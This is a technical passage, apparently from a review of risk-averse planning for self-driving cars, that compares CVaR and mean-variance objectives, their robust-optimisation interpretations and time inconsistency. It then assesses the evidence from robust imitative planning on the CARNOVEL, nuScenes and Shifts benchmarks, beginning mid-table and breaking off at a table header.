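| 0.1 | −10 | −2 | −18.5 |
| 0.05 | −20 | −2 | −21.5 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −2 | −27.5 |

The normal formula is too pessimistic at α = 0.2 for the plan that may crash, roughly right at 0.05 and far too optimistic at 0.01. It is far too pessimistic at all three levels for the mirror image. The standard deviation measures distance from the average in both directions, so the objective treats a possible crash and a possible windfall the same way whatever the value of λ.

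### The lowest average over nearby weightings

The dual form of CVaR showed that it equals the lowest average score over a set of reweighted cases. The standard-deviation form has a similar interpretation, with a different limit on the weights. Let $q_k$ be the new probability of case $k$. The chi-square distance between the new and old probabilities is

$$\sum_k \frac{(q_k - p_k)^2}{p_k} = \sum_k p_k t_k^2, \qquad\text{where } t_k = \frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1$$

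is the relative change in each probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the $p_k t_k$ add up to zero. For any weights within a distance ρ, the new average therefore satisfies

$$\sum_k q_k R_k = \mathbb{E}[R] + \sum_k p_k t_k\big(R_k - \mathbb{E}[R]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be. The weights that reach the limit have $t_k = -\sqrt{\rho}\,(R_k - \mathbb{E}[R])/\mathrm{SD}(R)$, so they shift probability from high scores to low ones in proportion to each score's distance from the average. The standard-deviation form with λ = √ρ is therefore the lowest average within a distance ρ, provided no weight has to be negative. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives this derivation for losses.

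Plan C breaks this condition at λ = 1. The formula gives each −4 a weight of 0.3 and the 0 a weight of −0.2. These weights add up to 1 and give an average of −4.8, which matches the table but is below −4, the plan's worst score and so the lowest average that genuine probabilities can give. The negative weight also explains the failure of monotonicity, because further improving a case with negative weight lowers the result. A case has negative weight when its score is more than $\mathrm{SD}(R)/\lambda$ above the average, which is the same condition found earlier.

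The variance form has a matching interpretation. The weights can move any distance, but the objective adds the chi-square distance, divided by 4λ, to the average. Forbidding negative weights in that calculation gives the repaired objective of Černý and colleagues, with the same value of about −3.94 for plan C. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* presents the repair this way and credits it to Maccheroni and others (2009).

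Duchi and Namkoong prove that with enough cases the formula is very likely to be exact. Their theorem requires the number of cases to be at least 44 times the squared range of the scores divided by their variance. The variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range, so the theorem needs at least 176 cases and does not apply to an ensemble of five.

They also point out that the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation is generally not a concave function of the plan, even if every model's score is. A planner that improves a path in small steps can therefore get stuck on a local peak. The lowest average over non-negative weights stays concave because it is the minimum of many concave functions, so it makes the search easier as well as restoring monotonicity.

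Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, obtains a related result for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the divergence is at most a small number η, the lowest average score is approximately $\mathbb{E}[R] - \sqrt{2\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. The next term in Lam's expansion depends on skewness, and it lowers this average further for distributions with a long tail of bad scores. For a plan that rarely crashes, the standard deviation alone therefore understates how much a modest change in probabilities could lower the average score.

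The chi-square interpretation also gives a penalty that remains safe without the normal assumption. CVaR allows no case to become more than 1/α times as likely, and any weights that respect this limit are within a chi-square distance of 1/α − 1. For every distribution, then,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1}\;\mathrm{SD}(R).$$

At α = 0.05 the multiplier is 4.36, more than twice the 2.06 for a normal distribution. At α = 0.01 it is 9.95, and the CVaR of the plan that may crash equals the bound, at −100. A designer who used these multipliers would never score a plan above its CVaR, but would reject many good plans just because their scores vary.

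Like CVaR, these penalties cannot account for a danger that none of the models predicts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that a limit on either Kullback–Leibler divergence or chi-square distance excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the original distribution.

### Which variance the objective penalises

Papers on cautious planning penalise three different quantities, all called variance or uncertainty. A plan favoured under one penalty can be rejected under another.

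Filos and colleagues mean the variance of the score across models. Their total score also includes a term for reaching the goal, but this term is the same under every model, so it changes the average but not the variance. The penalty therefore depends only on disagreement among the models about whether an expert would drive this way.

The variance of outcomes measures how much a plan's result would differ from one drive to the next, even if the model were right. Rigter describes work in which the planner is given the probabilities of all events and penalises the variance of the total cost. This penalty can be small even in an unfamiliar scene, because the model may wrongly predict much the same result every time.

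Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive penalties on both quantities from a single robust objective. One limit, $\rho_1$, applies to reweighting the models, and another, $\rho_2$, applies to reweighting the outcomes within each model. For scores and small chi-square limits, the lowest average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \sqrt{\rho_1}\;\mathrm{SD}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big) \;-\; \sqrt{\rho_2}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{SD}(R \mid \theta)\big],$$

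where $\theta$ is the model. For the earlier pair of models, with averages of 8 and 4 and variances of 1 and 9, the standard deviation across the averages is 2. The standard deviations within the models are 1 and 3, which also average 2. With equal limits, the two penalties are therefore the same size. A designer who wants caution in unfamiliar scenes without timidity in busy traffic could make $\rho_1$ large and $\rho_2$ small.

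Henaff and colleagues penalise the variance of predicted states. Their model predicts an image of the traffic around the car, along with the car's position and velocity. They compute the variance of each predicted number across several dropout runs and add up these variances. The total measures the model's uncertainty about what the world will look like and does not take the score into account. Because the sum mixes image values with positions and velocities, they have to normalise it to put these predictions on a comparable scale.

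Uncertainty about states and uncertainty about scores can differ widely. Suppose one model places a distant truck 40 metres away and another places it 60 metres away, but the plan scores the same in both cases. The variance of the predicted distance is 100 square metres, while the variance of the score is zero. Now suppose one model predicts the car will clear a parked van by 20 centimetres, and the other predicts an overlap of 20 centimetres. The variance of the predicted gap is only 0.04 square metres, but if a crash scores −100 and a clear pass scores 0, the variance of the score is 2,500. More generally, Gotoh and colleagues note that their penalty for disagreement between models stays small when the expected cost is similar under all of them, however much the models' parameters vary.

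A penalty on disagreement between the models' predicted states can still be useful, because it keeps a policy close to situations covered by the training data, even where the disagreement does not affect the score. But only a penalty on the variance of the score across models gives a mean-variance objective over model uncertainty in the strict sense. This section's results on CVaR and reweighted models do not apply to a penalty on predicted states.

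## Risk over a whole drive rather than a single decision

The examples so far gave each plan one score and compared the plans once. A drive is a long series of decisions, and its return is the total of the rewards the car collects. A designer applying CVaR to a whole drive has to decide where in the calculation to put it. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares three options. In the table, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V_t$ is the value of the drive from that step on.

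| Kind of risk | Formula | What the car is cautious about |
|---|---|---|
| Static | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T)$ | The worst fraction α of whole drives |
| Nested | $V_t = r_t + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V_{t+1})$ | The worst fraction α of what may follow, at every step |
| Per-step | $V_t = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_t) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]$ | The worst fraction α of what may be true now, out of sight |

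### When the preferred plan reverses

Suppose a car sets off with α = 0.5. The road is clear with probability 0.5, and the return is then 0. Otherwise something blocks the lane, and the car can either stop, for a guaranteed return of −5, or squeeze past, for a return of 0 or −8 with equal probability.

| Choice if the lane is blocked | Average from the start | CVaR from the start | CVaR at the blockage |
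|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −2.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Squeeze past | −2 | −4 | −8 |

Judged from the start of the drive, squeezing past is better. It leads to −8 on only a quarter of drives, so the worst half of drives is an equal mix of −8 and 0. Once the blockage appears, a clear road is no longer possible, and the worst half of the remaining cases is all −8. Stopping is now better, although the original plan already allowed for the blockage. This reversal is called time inconsistency. It cannot happen when the objective is the average outcome, because the average from the start is the sum of the two branches' averages, weighted by their probabilities.

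The reversal can leave the car worse off by its own measure. Suppose there is also a side road with a certain return of −4.5. At the start, the plan to squeeze past the blockage has a CVaR of −4, so the car stays on the main road. At the blockage it recalculates and stops, so its drives have a CVaR of −5, which is worse than the side road's −4.5. Driving planners can have this problem because they replan several times a second, usually with the same α each time.

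Mean-variance objectives have the same flaw. At λ = 0.08, squeezing past scores higher than stopping when evaluated from the start (−2.96 versus −3) but lower when evaluated at the blockage (−5.28 versus −5).

### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR removes the inconsistency by settling the later decision first. At the blockage, the car would choose to stop, which has a value of −5. The calculation then works back to the start, where the main road offers 0 or −5 and has a CVaR of −5. The car takes the side road if it is available. It never revises this plan, because the calculation at the start already used the ranking the car will apply at the blockage.

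The drawback of nested CVaR is that its pessimism accumulates. A policy of squeezing past is worth −8, because the calculation takes the worse half of the worse half. The effect is much stronger over a longer drive. Suppose there are ten steps, each with an even chance of losing one point. The static CVaR at α = 0.5 is about −6.2. The nested CVaR is −10, the result of losing a point at every step, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

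Nested CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR. Suppose half of all drives return −20 for certain, while the other half crash 10% of the time, for −100, and otherwise return 0. At α = 0.5, the inner CVaR of the second kind of drive is −20, so the nested value is also −20. The static CVaR is −28, because the worst half of all drives includes every crash (5% of drives) and the remaining 45% return −20. A nested calculation can therefore dilute a severe outcome whose probability at its own step is below α.

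### Keeping a running total

A planner can still optimise static CVaR by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the drive, if the car's current state includes the reward collected so far. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) does this using the optimisation formula, which turns CVaR into a threshold $c$ minus 1/α times the average shortfall below $c$. For a fixed $c$, the planner only has to minimise the average shortfall, which it can do by working backwards. The state must include that reward because the shortfall depends on the whole return. The planner solves the problem for each threshold and keeps the best solution.

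In the blockage example, the best threshold is 0. With this threshold, the average shortfall measured from the start is 2 for squeezing past and 2.5 for stopping. The car keeps the threshold it chose at the start, so the ranking no longer reverses at the blockage, where the average shortfall is 4 for squeezing past and 5 for stopping.

The running total can change the decision. If the car reached the blockage 6 points ahead, stopping would leave it with 1 point and no shortfall, while squeezing past could take it to −2, so it should stop. If it arrived with a total below zero, every outcome would fall short of the threshold. Minimising the average shortfall would then be the same as maximising the average return, so it should squeeze past. A car that follows static CVaR exactly therefore stops being cautious once a drive has gone badly enough, which would be hard to justify to its passengers.

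A running total of reward can take any value, so tracking it gives the planner far more states to handle. Stachowicz and Levine avoid this by considering only policies that do not depend on past reward.

The same device works for the mean-variance objective, because the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R) = \max_m \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda(R - m)^2\big].$$

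For a fixed $m$, this is again an average of a quantity that depends only on the final total. The difficulty is the number of possible totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that maximising the average return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard. Choosing a policy by VaR is also NP-hard.

A simple example shows that the penalised form is hard too. Suppose half of all drives return a fixed $K$. On the other half, the car passes a series of junctions and can take or leave a known whole-number bonus at each. If the bonuses it takes add up to $S$, the average return is $(K + S)/2$ and the variance is $(S - K)^2/4$. The objective is highest at $S = K + 1/\lambda$, so the best policy takes the bonuses whose sum is closest to that number. Finding them is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, and 30 junctions already allow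 more than a billion combinations. If all the bonuses are small, many combinations share a total and the problem becomes easy. In practice, a planner can round the totals and accept an approximate answer.

### A budget of model errors

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connect static CVaR to errors in the model that predicts each step. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the true probability of what happens at step $t$ is $\delta_t$ times the predicted one, the drive as a whole is $\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T$ times as likely as the model predicts. By CVaR's dual form, the static CVaR is the lowest average return over all reweightings in which no drive becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. It is therefore also the lowest average return over all model errors that satisfy

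$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

on every possible drive. At α = 0.05 the budget is 20. One step can be 20 times as likely as predicted, or ten steps can each be about 1.35 times as likely. Nested CVaR grants a fresh factor of 20 at every step, which over ten steps multiplies up to about 10 trillion. For a car in an unfamiliar scene, where the model may be somewhat wrong at every step, a shared budget can be too small and a fresh one at every step is usually far too large.

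Chow and colleagues also proposed a way to optimise static CVaR without a running total. The planner carries a tail fraction instead, which changes as the drive unfolds. If state $s$ has probability $p_s$, then for any fixed policy

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{q_s \le p_s/\alpha}\; \sum_s q_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s),$$

where the weights $q_s$ add up to 1. A tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than a running total. To find the best policy, their method picks the best action in each state for every tail fraction, and then takes the minimum over the weights.

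Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this last step can fail, however fine the grid. The blockage example fails this way if we change the return on a clear road from 0 to −1. With α = 0.5, the weight on the blockage can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tail fraction at the blockage equals that weight.

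| Weight on the blockage | Stop | Squeeze past | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 0.8 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| 1 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Lowest over all weights | −5 | −4.5 | −4.2 |

The true CVaRs are −5 for stopping and −4.5 for squeezing past. The method gives −4.2, which no policy achieves, even a randomized one. The figure is too high because the method picks the better action separately at each weight, whereas the car must follow one policy, whose CVaR is its value at the weight that is worst for that policy. The two actions tie at the weight the method selects, so it may return stopping, which has the worse CVaR.

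*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to this gap between the value the method gives a policy and the policy's real static CVaR. Hau and colleagues stress that the formula still correctly evaluates a fixed policy, and that methods with a running total are unaffected. They list vehicle motion planning among the applications that relied on the faulty step, along with an extension Rigter developed to guard against both model uncertainty and outcome uncertainty. The error is therefore directly relevant to attempts to use static CVaR in unfamiliar settings.

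### Training on pessimistic predictions

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses nested risk to keep a policy close to its training data in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions in the real environment. An ensemble of models is trained to predict the next state and the reward, and the policy practises on short simulated runs that start from recorded states. At each step, the program draws several possible next states from the ensemble and ranks them by their estimated value. With CVaR, the run continues from one of the states in the worst fraction α. The policy learns from these runs together with the original recordings.

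In an unfamiliar state, the models' predictions differ widely, so the run tends to continue from a bad predicted outcome and the policy learns to avoid such states. In a one-step illustration, the action with the highest predicted average lay outside the range of recorded actions. The best action under CVaR at α = 0.1 lay inside that range, but it was not the recorded action with the best average, because that action had noisier results.

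To see how the two kinds of uncertainty combine, Rigter and colleagues work out a case with normal distributions. Let $\sigma_E$ be the disagreement between the models and $\sigma_A$ the spread of outcomes within each. If the value changes by $K$ for each unit of change in the next state, CVaR lowers it by

$$\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2},$$

with the same multiplier as in the earlier formula for normally distributed scores. The square root has an awkward consequence for driving. On a quiet road with $\sigma_A = 0$, a disagreement of 1 raises the square root from 0 to 1. In traffic with $\sigma_A = 3$, the same disagreement raises it only from 3 to about 3.16. A policy trained this way could therefore react strongly to an unfamiliar quiet road and hardly at all to an unfamiliar busy one. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate settings for the two kinds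 of uncertainty as future work.

The experiments covered simulated robots, currency exchange and HIV treatment, but not driving. On twelve standard robot datasets, in which outcomes are not random, the method was competitive with the best methods that ignore risk. Removing the pessimistic sampling made training unstable or lowered performance on many of these datasets, and replacing the ensemble with a single model made training unstable on some. These results support the idea that caution about model uncertainty keeps a policy near its training data.

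The currency task gives less support. The method raised the average of the worst 10% of runs from 31 to 64 on a normalised scale, but a version with a single model reached 61, so almost all of the gain came from caution about the fluctuating exchange rate, a source of outcome uncertainty.

Each model in Rigter and colleagues' method predicts a single normal distribution, so it cannot represent a driver who will turn either left or right but not go straight on. They also chose the caution setting and the length of the simulated runs by testing policies in the real task, which is impossible for a scene that nobody has foreseen. They favour nested risk because at every step it discourages the policy from leaving the data, and because static risk would need full-length simulated runs, in which model errors compound. But they acknowledge that nested risk can be too conservative and is hard to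 interpret, and they judged their results by static CVaR.

### Planners that search ahead

Two planners from 2026 apply CVaR at run time rather than during training. Both rely on a given world model, so their tests cover hidden facts and chance outcomes, not unfamiliar scenes.

Pariente and Indelman use per-step risk. Their planner represents uncertainty about the current state with a few hundred weighted guesses, called particles. It computes the CVaR of the immediate reward across the particles, then averages over possible futures as usual. In the blockage example, its choice would depend on the source of the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about whether the gap is currently wide enough, squeezing past has a CVaR of −8 and the car stops. If the outcome depends on what an oncoming driver does next, the planner uses the average of −4 and the car squeezes past. In principle, the hidden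 state could include which model in an ensemble is right, so per-step risk would also reflect model uncertainty, but Pariente and Indelman did not test this.

Per-step risk requires changing only the reward calculation in an existing planner. It also has stronger guarantees than nested CVaR. The bound on the error from sampling possible futures does not depend on α, and the bound on the error from using particles contains the factor $1/\alpha$ once. For nested CVaR, the corresponding factor multiplies at each step, so at α = 0.1 over ten steps it is 10 billion rather than 10. These bounds are upper limits, not measured errors, and the proof for per-step risk requires more particles than the 200 used in the experiments.

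Pariente and Indelman modified two existing planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran 500 trials in each of four small simulated worlds. In a chase game, two danger areas gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise. The average reward is zero, so a planner that maximises the average is not penalised for entering them. Ordinary POMCPOW spent 4.03 steps per trial in the danger areas, compared with 0.04 for per-step CVaR and 0.02 for nested CVaR. The results were less clear when the task was to push an object past an obstacle.

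| Objective | PFT-DPW: collisions | PFT-DPW: reached goal | POMCPOW: collisions | POMCPOW: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.83 | 68% | 2.79 | 64% |
| Nested CVaR | 3.60 | 59% | 2.18 | 71% |
| Per-step CVaR | 1.78 | 27% | 1.66 | 33% |

Planners using per-step CVaR had the fewest collisions but often abandoned the task, because the way to the goal led close to the obstacle. With nested CVaR, one planner collided less and reached the goal more often, while the other did worse on both measures, so the experiment does not establish which kind of risk is better in general. Pariente and Indelman also note that per-step CVaR does not control the worst total returns, and may underestimate the risk of a whole run when bad steps tend to occur together. Their planners had four seconds of planning time before each step, far longer than a car in traffic can wait.

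In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build nested CVaR into Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and arranges them in a tree of actions and consequences. The search normally stores the average result of each action, but theirs stores a distribution of results so it can compute a CVaR. One version, CATSO, sorts the results into a fixed number of bins, and the other, PATSO, keeps individual results and merges close ones when memory runs short. With $n$ simulated futures, the expected error in the estimated nested value shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound on the error takes four times as many simulations. The proof assumes a limited depth, a finite number of actions and next states, and a single best action at each point. Binning and merging add errors that grow as α shrinks.

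In four of five small test problems, CATSO and PATSO both had far fewer disasters than standard tree search. On a grid with a windy cliff edge, for example, the agent fell off about 8 times in 200 runs with standard search and never with either new method. The fifth problem was a toy road network in which a stretch of highway usually carries a small penalty but has a 40% chance of a penalty of 10. Only PATSO clearly helped there. At α = 0.05, it raised the static CVaR from −31.7 to −28.2 and cut the number of worst-case highway outcomes from 2.8 per 200 drives to zero. CATSO reached −31.4 and had 3.4 such outcomes, even though its estimate of the best nested value was more accurate than PATSO's.

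## Robust imitative planning and its test on unfamiliar roads

Planners that search ahead need a model of how traffic will behave, and on an unfamiliar road that model may be wrong. Filos and colleagues designed robust imitative planning (RIP) for this situation. RIP trains several models of how an expert drives and combines their scores to choose a plan. They also suggested CVaR and mean-variance objectives for RIP, so its results are a natural place to look for evidence about both.

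### How RIP scores and improves a plan

RIP scores a path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. A neural network reads the sensor data and predicts the car's next position as a normal distribution. It then predicts the following position from the sensor data and the positions so far, and continues in this way to the end of the plan. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. With $x_t$ for the position at step $t$, the log-likelihood of a plan $\tau$ is

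$$\log q(\tau \mid o) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \mu(x_{<t}, o),\ \Sigma(x_{<t}, o)\big),$$

where $o$ is the sensor data and the network computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ at each step. Training adjusts the network to raise the log-likelihood of the paths the expert drove.

Each step has a single most likely position, but several paths can still be likely. At a junction, a slight lean to the left in the first few positions shifts all the later predictions to the left. The network can therefore give high scores to both the left and right turns and a low score to driving straight into the kerb.

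A single overconfident network can give a plan a far lower log-likelihood than the other networks do. If a network predicts a position with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, a plan that passes 1 metre from that position loses 2 points of log-likelihood. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the same plan loses 50 points.

A navigation system supplies a goal position, and RIP adds a second log-likelihood that falls as the squared distance between the goal and the end of the plan grows. An earlier planner, the deep imitative model, uses one network and follows the plan with the highest sum of the two log-likelihoods. RIP instead trains $K$ networks, and the example in its code library, OATomobile, loads four.

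To find a good plan, RIP starts from a random path and repeatedly shifts all its positions in the direction that raises the combined score. The code sketch that Filos and colleagues published online uses plans of eight positions and 20 of these steps, so with four networks each plan takes 80 path evaluations. A conventional controller then turns the chosen positions into steering, throttle and braking.

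### Where CVaR and mean-variance fit in

The planner's formula leaves open how to combine the networks' scores:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\Big[\,A\big(s_1(\tau), \dots, s_K(\tau)\big) + \log p(G \mid \tau)\Big], \qquad s_k(\tau) = \log q_k(\tau \mid o).$$

Here $G$ is the goal and $A$ is the combining rule. All versions of RIP use the same networks, goal term and search, and differ only in $A$. In the table, $\bar s$ is the average of the $K$ scores.

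| Rule | $A$ | Results in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | $s_1$ | Yes |
| Best case | $\max_k s_k$ | Yes |
| Model averaging | $\bar s$ | Yes |
| Worst case | $\min_k s_k$ | Yes |
| CVaR at $\alpha = m/K$ | Average of the $m$ lowest $s_k$ | No |
| Mean-variance | $\bar s - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2$ | No |

Filos and colleagues discuss the last two rules in a single paragraph and report no results for either. They suggest CVaR as a softer alternative to the worst case, for ensembles that might contain a "pessimistic but trivial model". Poor starting assumptions or the approximations used in training could produce such a model. For example, suppose the fourth of four networks is useless and scores every plan −40.

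| Plan | Scores | Average | Lowest | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −6, −7, −8, −40 | −15.25 | −40 | **−24** |
| E | −2, −2, −14, −40 | **−14.5** | −40 | −27 |

The worst-case rule gives both plans −40, so only the goal term can separate them. Under CVaR, the useless network contributes equally to both plans, and the third network's scores of −8 and −14 lead it to select D. Averaging can also separate the plans despite the useless network, but it selects E. The argument therefore favours CVaR over the worst-case rule but not over averaging. If the useless network's scores varied at random between plans, CVaR would handle them worse than averaging does, because it would give them a weight of one-half instead of one-quarter.

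They suggest the mean-variance objective because it directly lowers the disagreement they use to detect unfamiliar scenes. Using it with log-likelihoods requires care, because scores that differ by tens of points have variances in the hundreds. At λ = 0.1, the monotonicity problem described earlier arises whenever one network scores a plan more than 5 points above the average, which could happen often with these scores.

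The code sketch published online has its worst-case and best-case branches swapped. It turns scores into losses by reversing their sign, but its worst-case branch then takes the smallest loss, which selects the most optimistic network. The sign of any rule added to the code is therefore worth checking. The formulas in the paper are correct, but if the experiments used the same logic as the sketch, the worst-case and best-case results below would also be swapped. The averaging results would not be affected.

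### The CARNOVEL test

To test RIP in closed loop, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All the planners learned from drives by the simulator's autopilot in one town, Town01. The test had seven routes with abnormal turns, four with hills, five with roundabouts and eleven in a busy town. Each planner drove every route ten times from randomly varied starting conditions, and a drive counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The percentages of successful drives were as follows:

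| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 20.0 ± 9.4 | 47.1 ± 14.5 |
| Best case | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 9.7 | 50.9 ± 20.6 |
| Model averaging | 84.3 ± 14.2 | **97.5** ± 7.9 | 38.0 ± 6.3 | **64.5** ± 23.3 |
| Worst case | **87.1** ± 14.2 | 87.5 ± 13.2 | **42.0** ± 6.3 | 62.7 ± 5.2 |

Averaging across the models accounts for most of the improvement over a single model. Using the worst case instead of the average helps a little on turns and roundabouts but hurts on hills and in the busy town. Over all 270 drives, the single model succeeded on about 53%, averaging on 70% and the worst case on 69%. The best-case rule uses the same ensemble but succeeded on only 51%, so having several networks is not enough by itself.

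The paper describes the ± figures as standard errors, but they match the standard deviations between the ten repeats. On hills, for example, averaging succeeded on 39 of 40 drives, so nine repeats must have had a success rate of 100% and one a rate of 75%. The standard deviation of those ten rates is 7.9 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. Recalculated this way, the gain from averaging over a single model is 27.5 points on hills, with a standard error of about 4, and 18 points on roundabouts, with a standard error of just under 4. The gains on turns and in the busy town are less certain, at 10 and 17 points with standard errors of about 6 and 9. The difference between the worst case and averaging approaches two standard errors only on hills, where the worst case scores 10 points lower.

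These smaller errors measure only how much the planners' results would vary on repeats of the same routes. The worst-case planner completed two of the five roundabouts in nine of the ten repeats and three in the other. The averaging planner completed two in nine repeats and one in the other. These steady counts suggest that the cars passed or failed the same routes almost every time. The difference between 42% and 38% is two drives out of fifty, and because those fifty drives covered only five routes, the sample for judging roundabouts in general is five. The repeats varied the starting conditions but used the same trained networks, so they don't show how much the results would change if the networks were trained again.

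Infraction rates give slightly more support to pessimism. The worst-case planner had fewer infractions per kilometre than averaging on turns (4.9 against 7.9), on roundabouts (4.3 against 5.5) and in the busy town (3.2 against 5.9), but more on hills (1.8 against 0.3). The single model had 5.6 on turns, 6.9 on hills, 6.2 on roundabouts and 8.5 in the busy town. Averaging had more infractions than the single model on abnormal turns, although it completed more of those drives cleanly. The spread between repeats was often more than half the figure itself.

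Filos and colleagues also compared RIP with other imitation learners and concluded that it consistently did better, with one exception. A planner that received the exact state of the simulated world, and so did not have to interpret sensor data, succeeded on 65.5% of drives in the busy town, about the same as averaging. This accurate information did not help the planner on road shapes it had never driven, where it succeeded on 3% of abnormal turns, 5% of hills and none of the roundabouts.

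At the time, planners trained in Town01 were commonly tested in Town02, where the deep imitative model succeeded on almost every drive. But it succeeded on only one drive in five on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

### Why averaging is already cautious

RIP averages the networks' log-likelihoods, so one network that assigns a plan a very low likelihood can outweigh the others. Suppose three networks give one plan a log-likelihood of −5 and the fourth gives it −45, while all four give a second plan −12. The averages are −15 and −12, so RIP selects the second plan, even though three of the four networks give the first plan a likelihood about 1,100 times ($e^{7}$) as high. If RIP instead took the logarithm of the average likelihood, the first plan would score about −5.3 and be selected.

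*Robust Imitative Planning*, a 2019 workshop paper by Tigas, Filos and colleagues that presents an earlier version of the work, lists the logarithm of the summed likelihoods as a "soft optimistic" baseline and the sum of the logarithms as a robust method. So moving from a single model to averaging in CARNOVEL also adds some caution. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that caution from the ordinary benefit of an ensemble, where averaging cancels out some of the networks' individual errors. A test that averages the likelihoods directly would help to separate them.

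The workshop paper also tests a softer version of the worst case, $-\log \sum_k 1/q_k$. This is almost the same as the minimum, so it is a poor substitute for CVaR. The lowest likelihood contributes the largest term, and the sum is at most $K$ times that term. The result is therefore between 0 and $\log K$ below the lowest log-likelihood. For four networks, $\log K$ is 1.4 points, which is negligible when networks disagree by tens of points. CVaR at α = 0.5 would instead give the second-lowest score as much weight as the lowest.

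### What the results imply for the untested rules

A plan's CVaR lies between its lowest score and its average score. Choosing plans by average score and by lowest score each succeeded on about 70% of the CARNOVEL drives, so one might expect CVaR to do the same. Even if CVaR matched the better of the two in each setting, it would succeed on 71%, only four more drives out of 270 than choosing by average score.

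This is a guess rather than a bound, because a rule whose values fall between those of two others can still choose a plan that neither would. In the first section's table of three plans, averaging chose A, the worst case chose B, and CVaR chose C. A plan like C could get a car around a roundabout where both A and B failed. But about 60% of roundabout drives failed under both rules, and if all the networks scored the same bad path highly there, CVaR would have failed too. The published success rates do not show which happened.

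The CARNOVEL results offer even less guidance on the mean-variance objective, because its value need not lie between the minimum and the average. In the standard-deviation form with $K$ networks, any λ above $\sqrt{K-1}$ (1.73 for four networks) gives a value below the lowest score whenever the networks disagree. No objective tested on CARNOVEL was that pessimistic. A small λ would keep the planner close to averaging, which the results suggest is a reasonable place to start.

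### Comparisons on recorded driving

Filos and colleagues ran a second experiment on nuScenes, a set of real drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The planners had no goal and only predicted where the recorded car would go. Filos and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

| Planner | Boston: average error (m) | Boston: final error (m) | Singapore: final error (m) |
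|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.64 | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Model averaging | 3.39 | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Worst case | **3.29** | **7.45** | **8.09** |

The worst-case objective did best in both cities, but averaging alone achieved 71% to 88% of its improvement over a single model. The reported errors here are small, at most 0.13 metres, so the ranking is clearer than in CARNOVEL. However, it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The competition that supplied the data had fixed the split between training and test scenes, so the researchers could not choose unfamiliar scenes for the test and claimed only that the networks had not trained on the test scenes.

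*Shifts* (2021), which presents data recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars, has the closest published comparison between averaging and a mean-variance objective in RIP. The task is to predict the movements of other vehicles over the next five seconds. The networks were trained on about 388,000 scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and the unfamiliar test set has about 9,900 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some with rain or snow. Each network generates ten paths, all the networks score every path, and the system keeps the top five. One version ranks the paths by their average score, and the other by the average minus one standard deviation, which is the standard-deviation form at λ = 1.

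The table shows the errors on the unfamiliar test set, averaged over the five paths and weighted by the system's confidence in each. The two rows use different kinds of network, and the second is the deep imitative model.

| Network | One network (m) | Five, ranked by average (m) | Five, ranked by average minus SD (m) |
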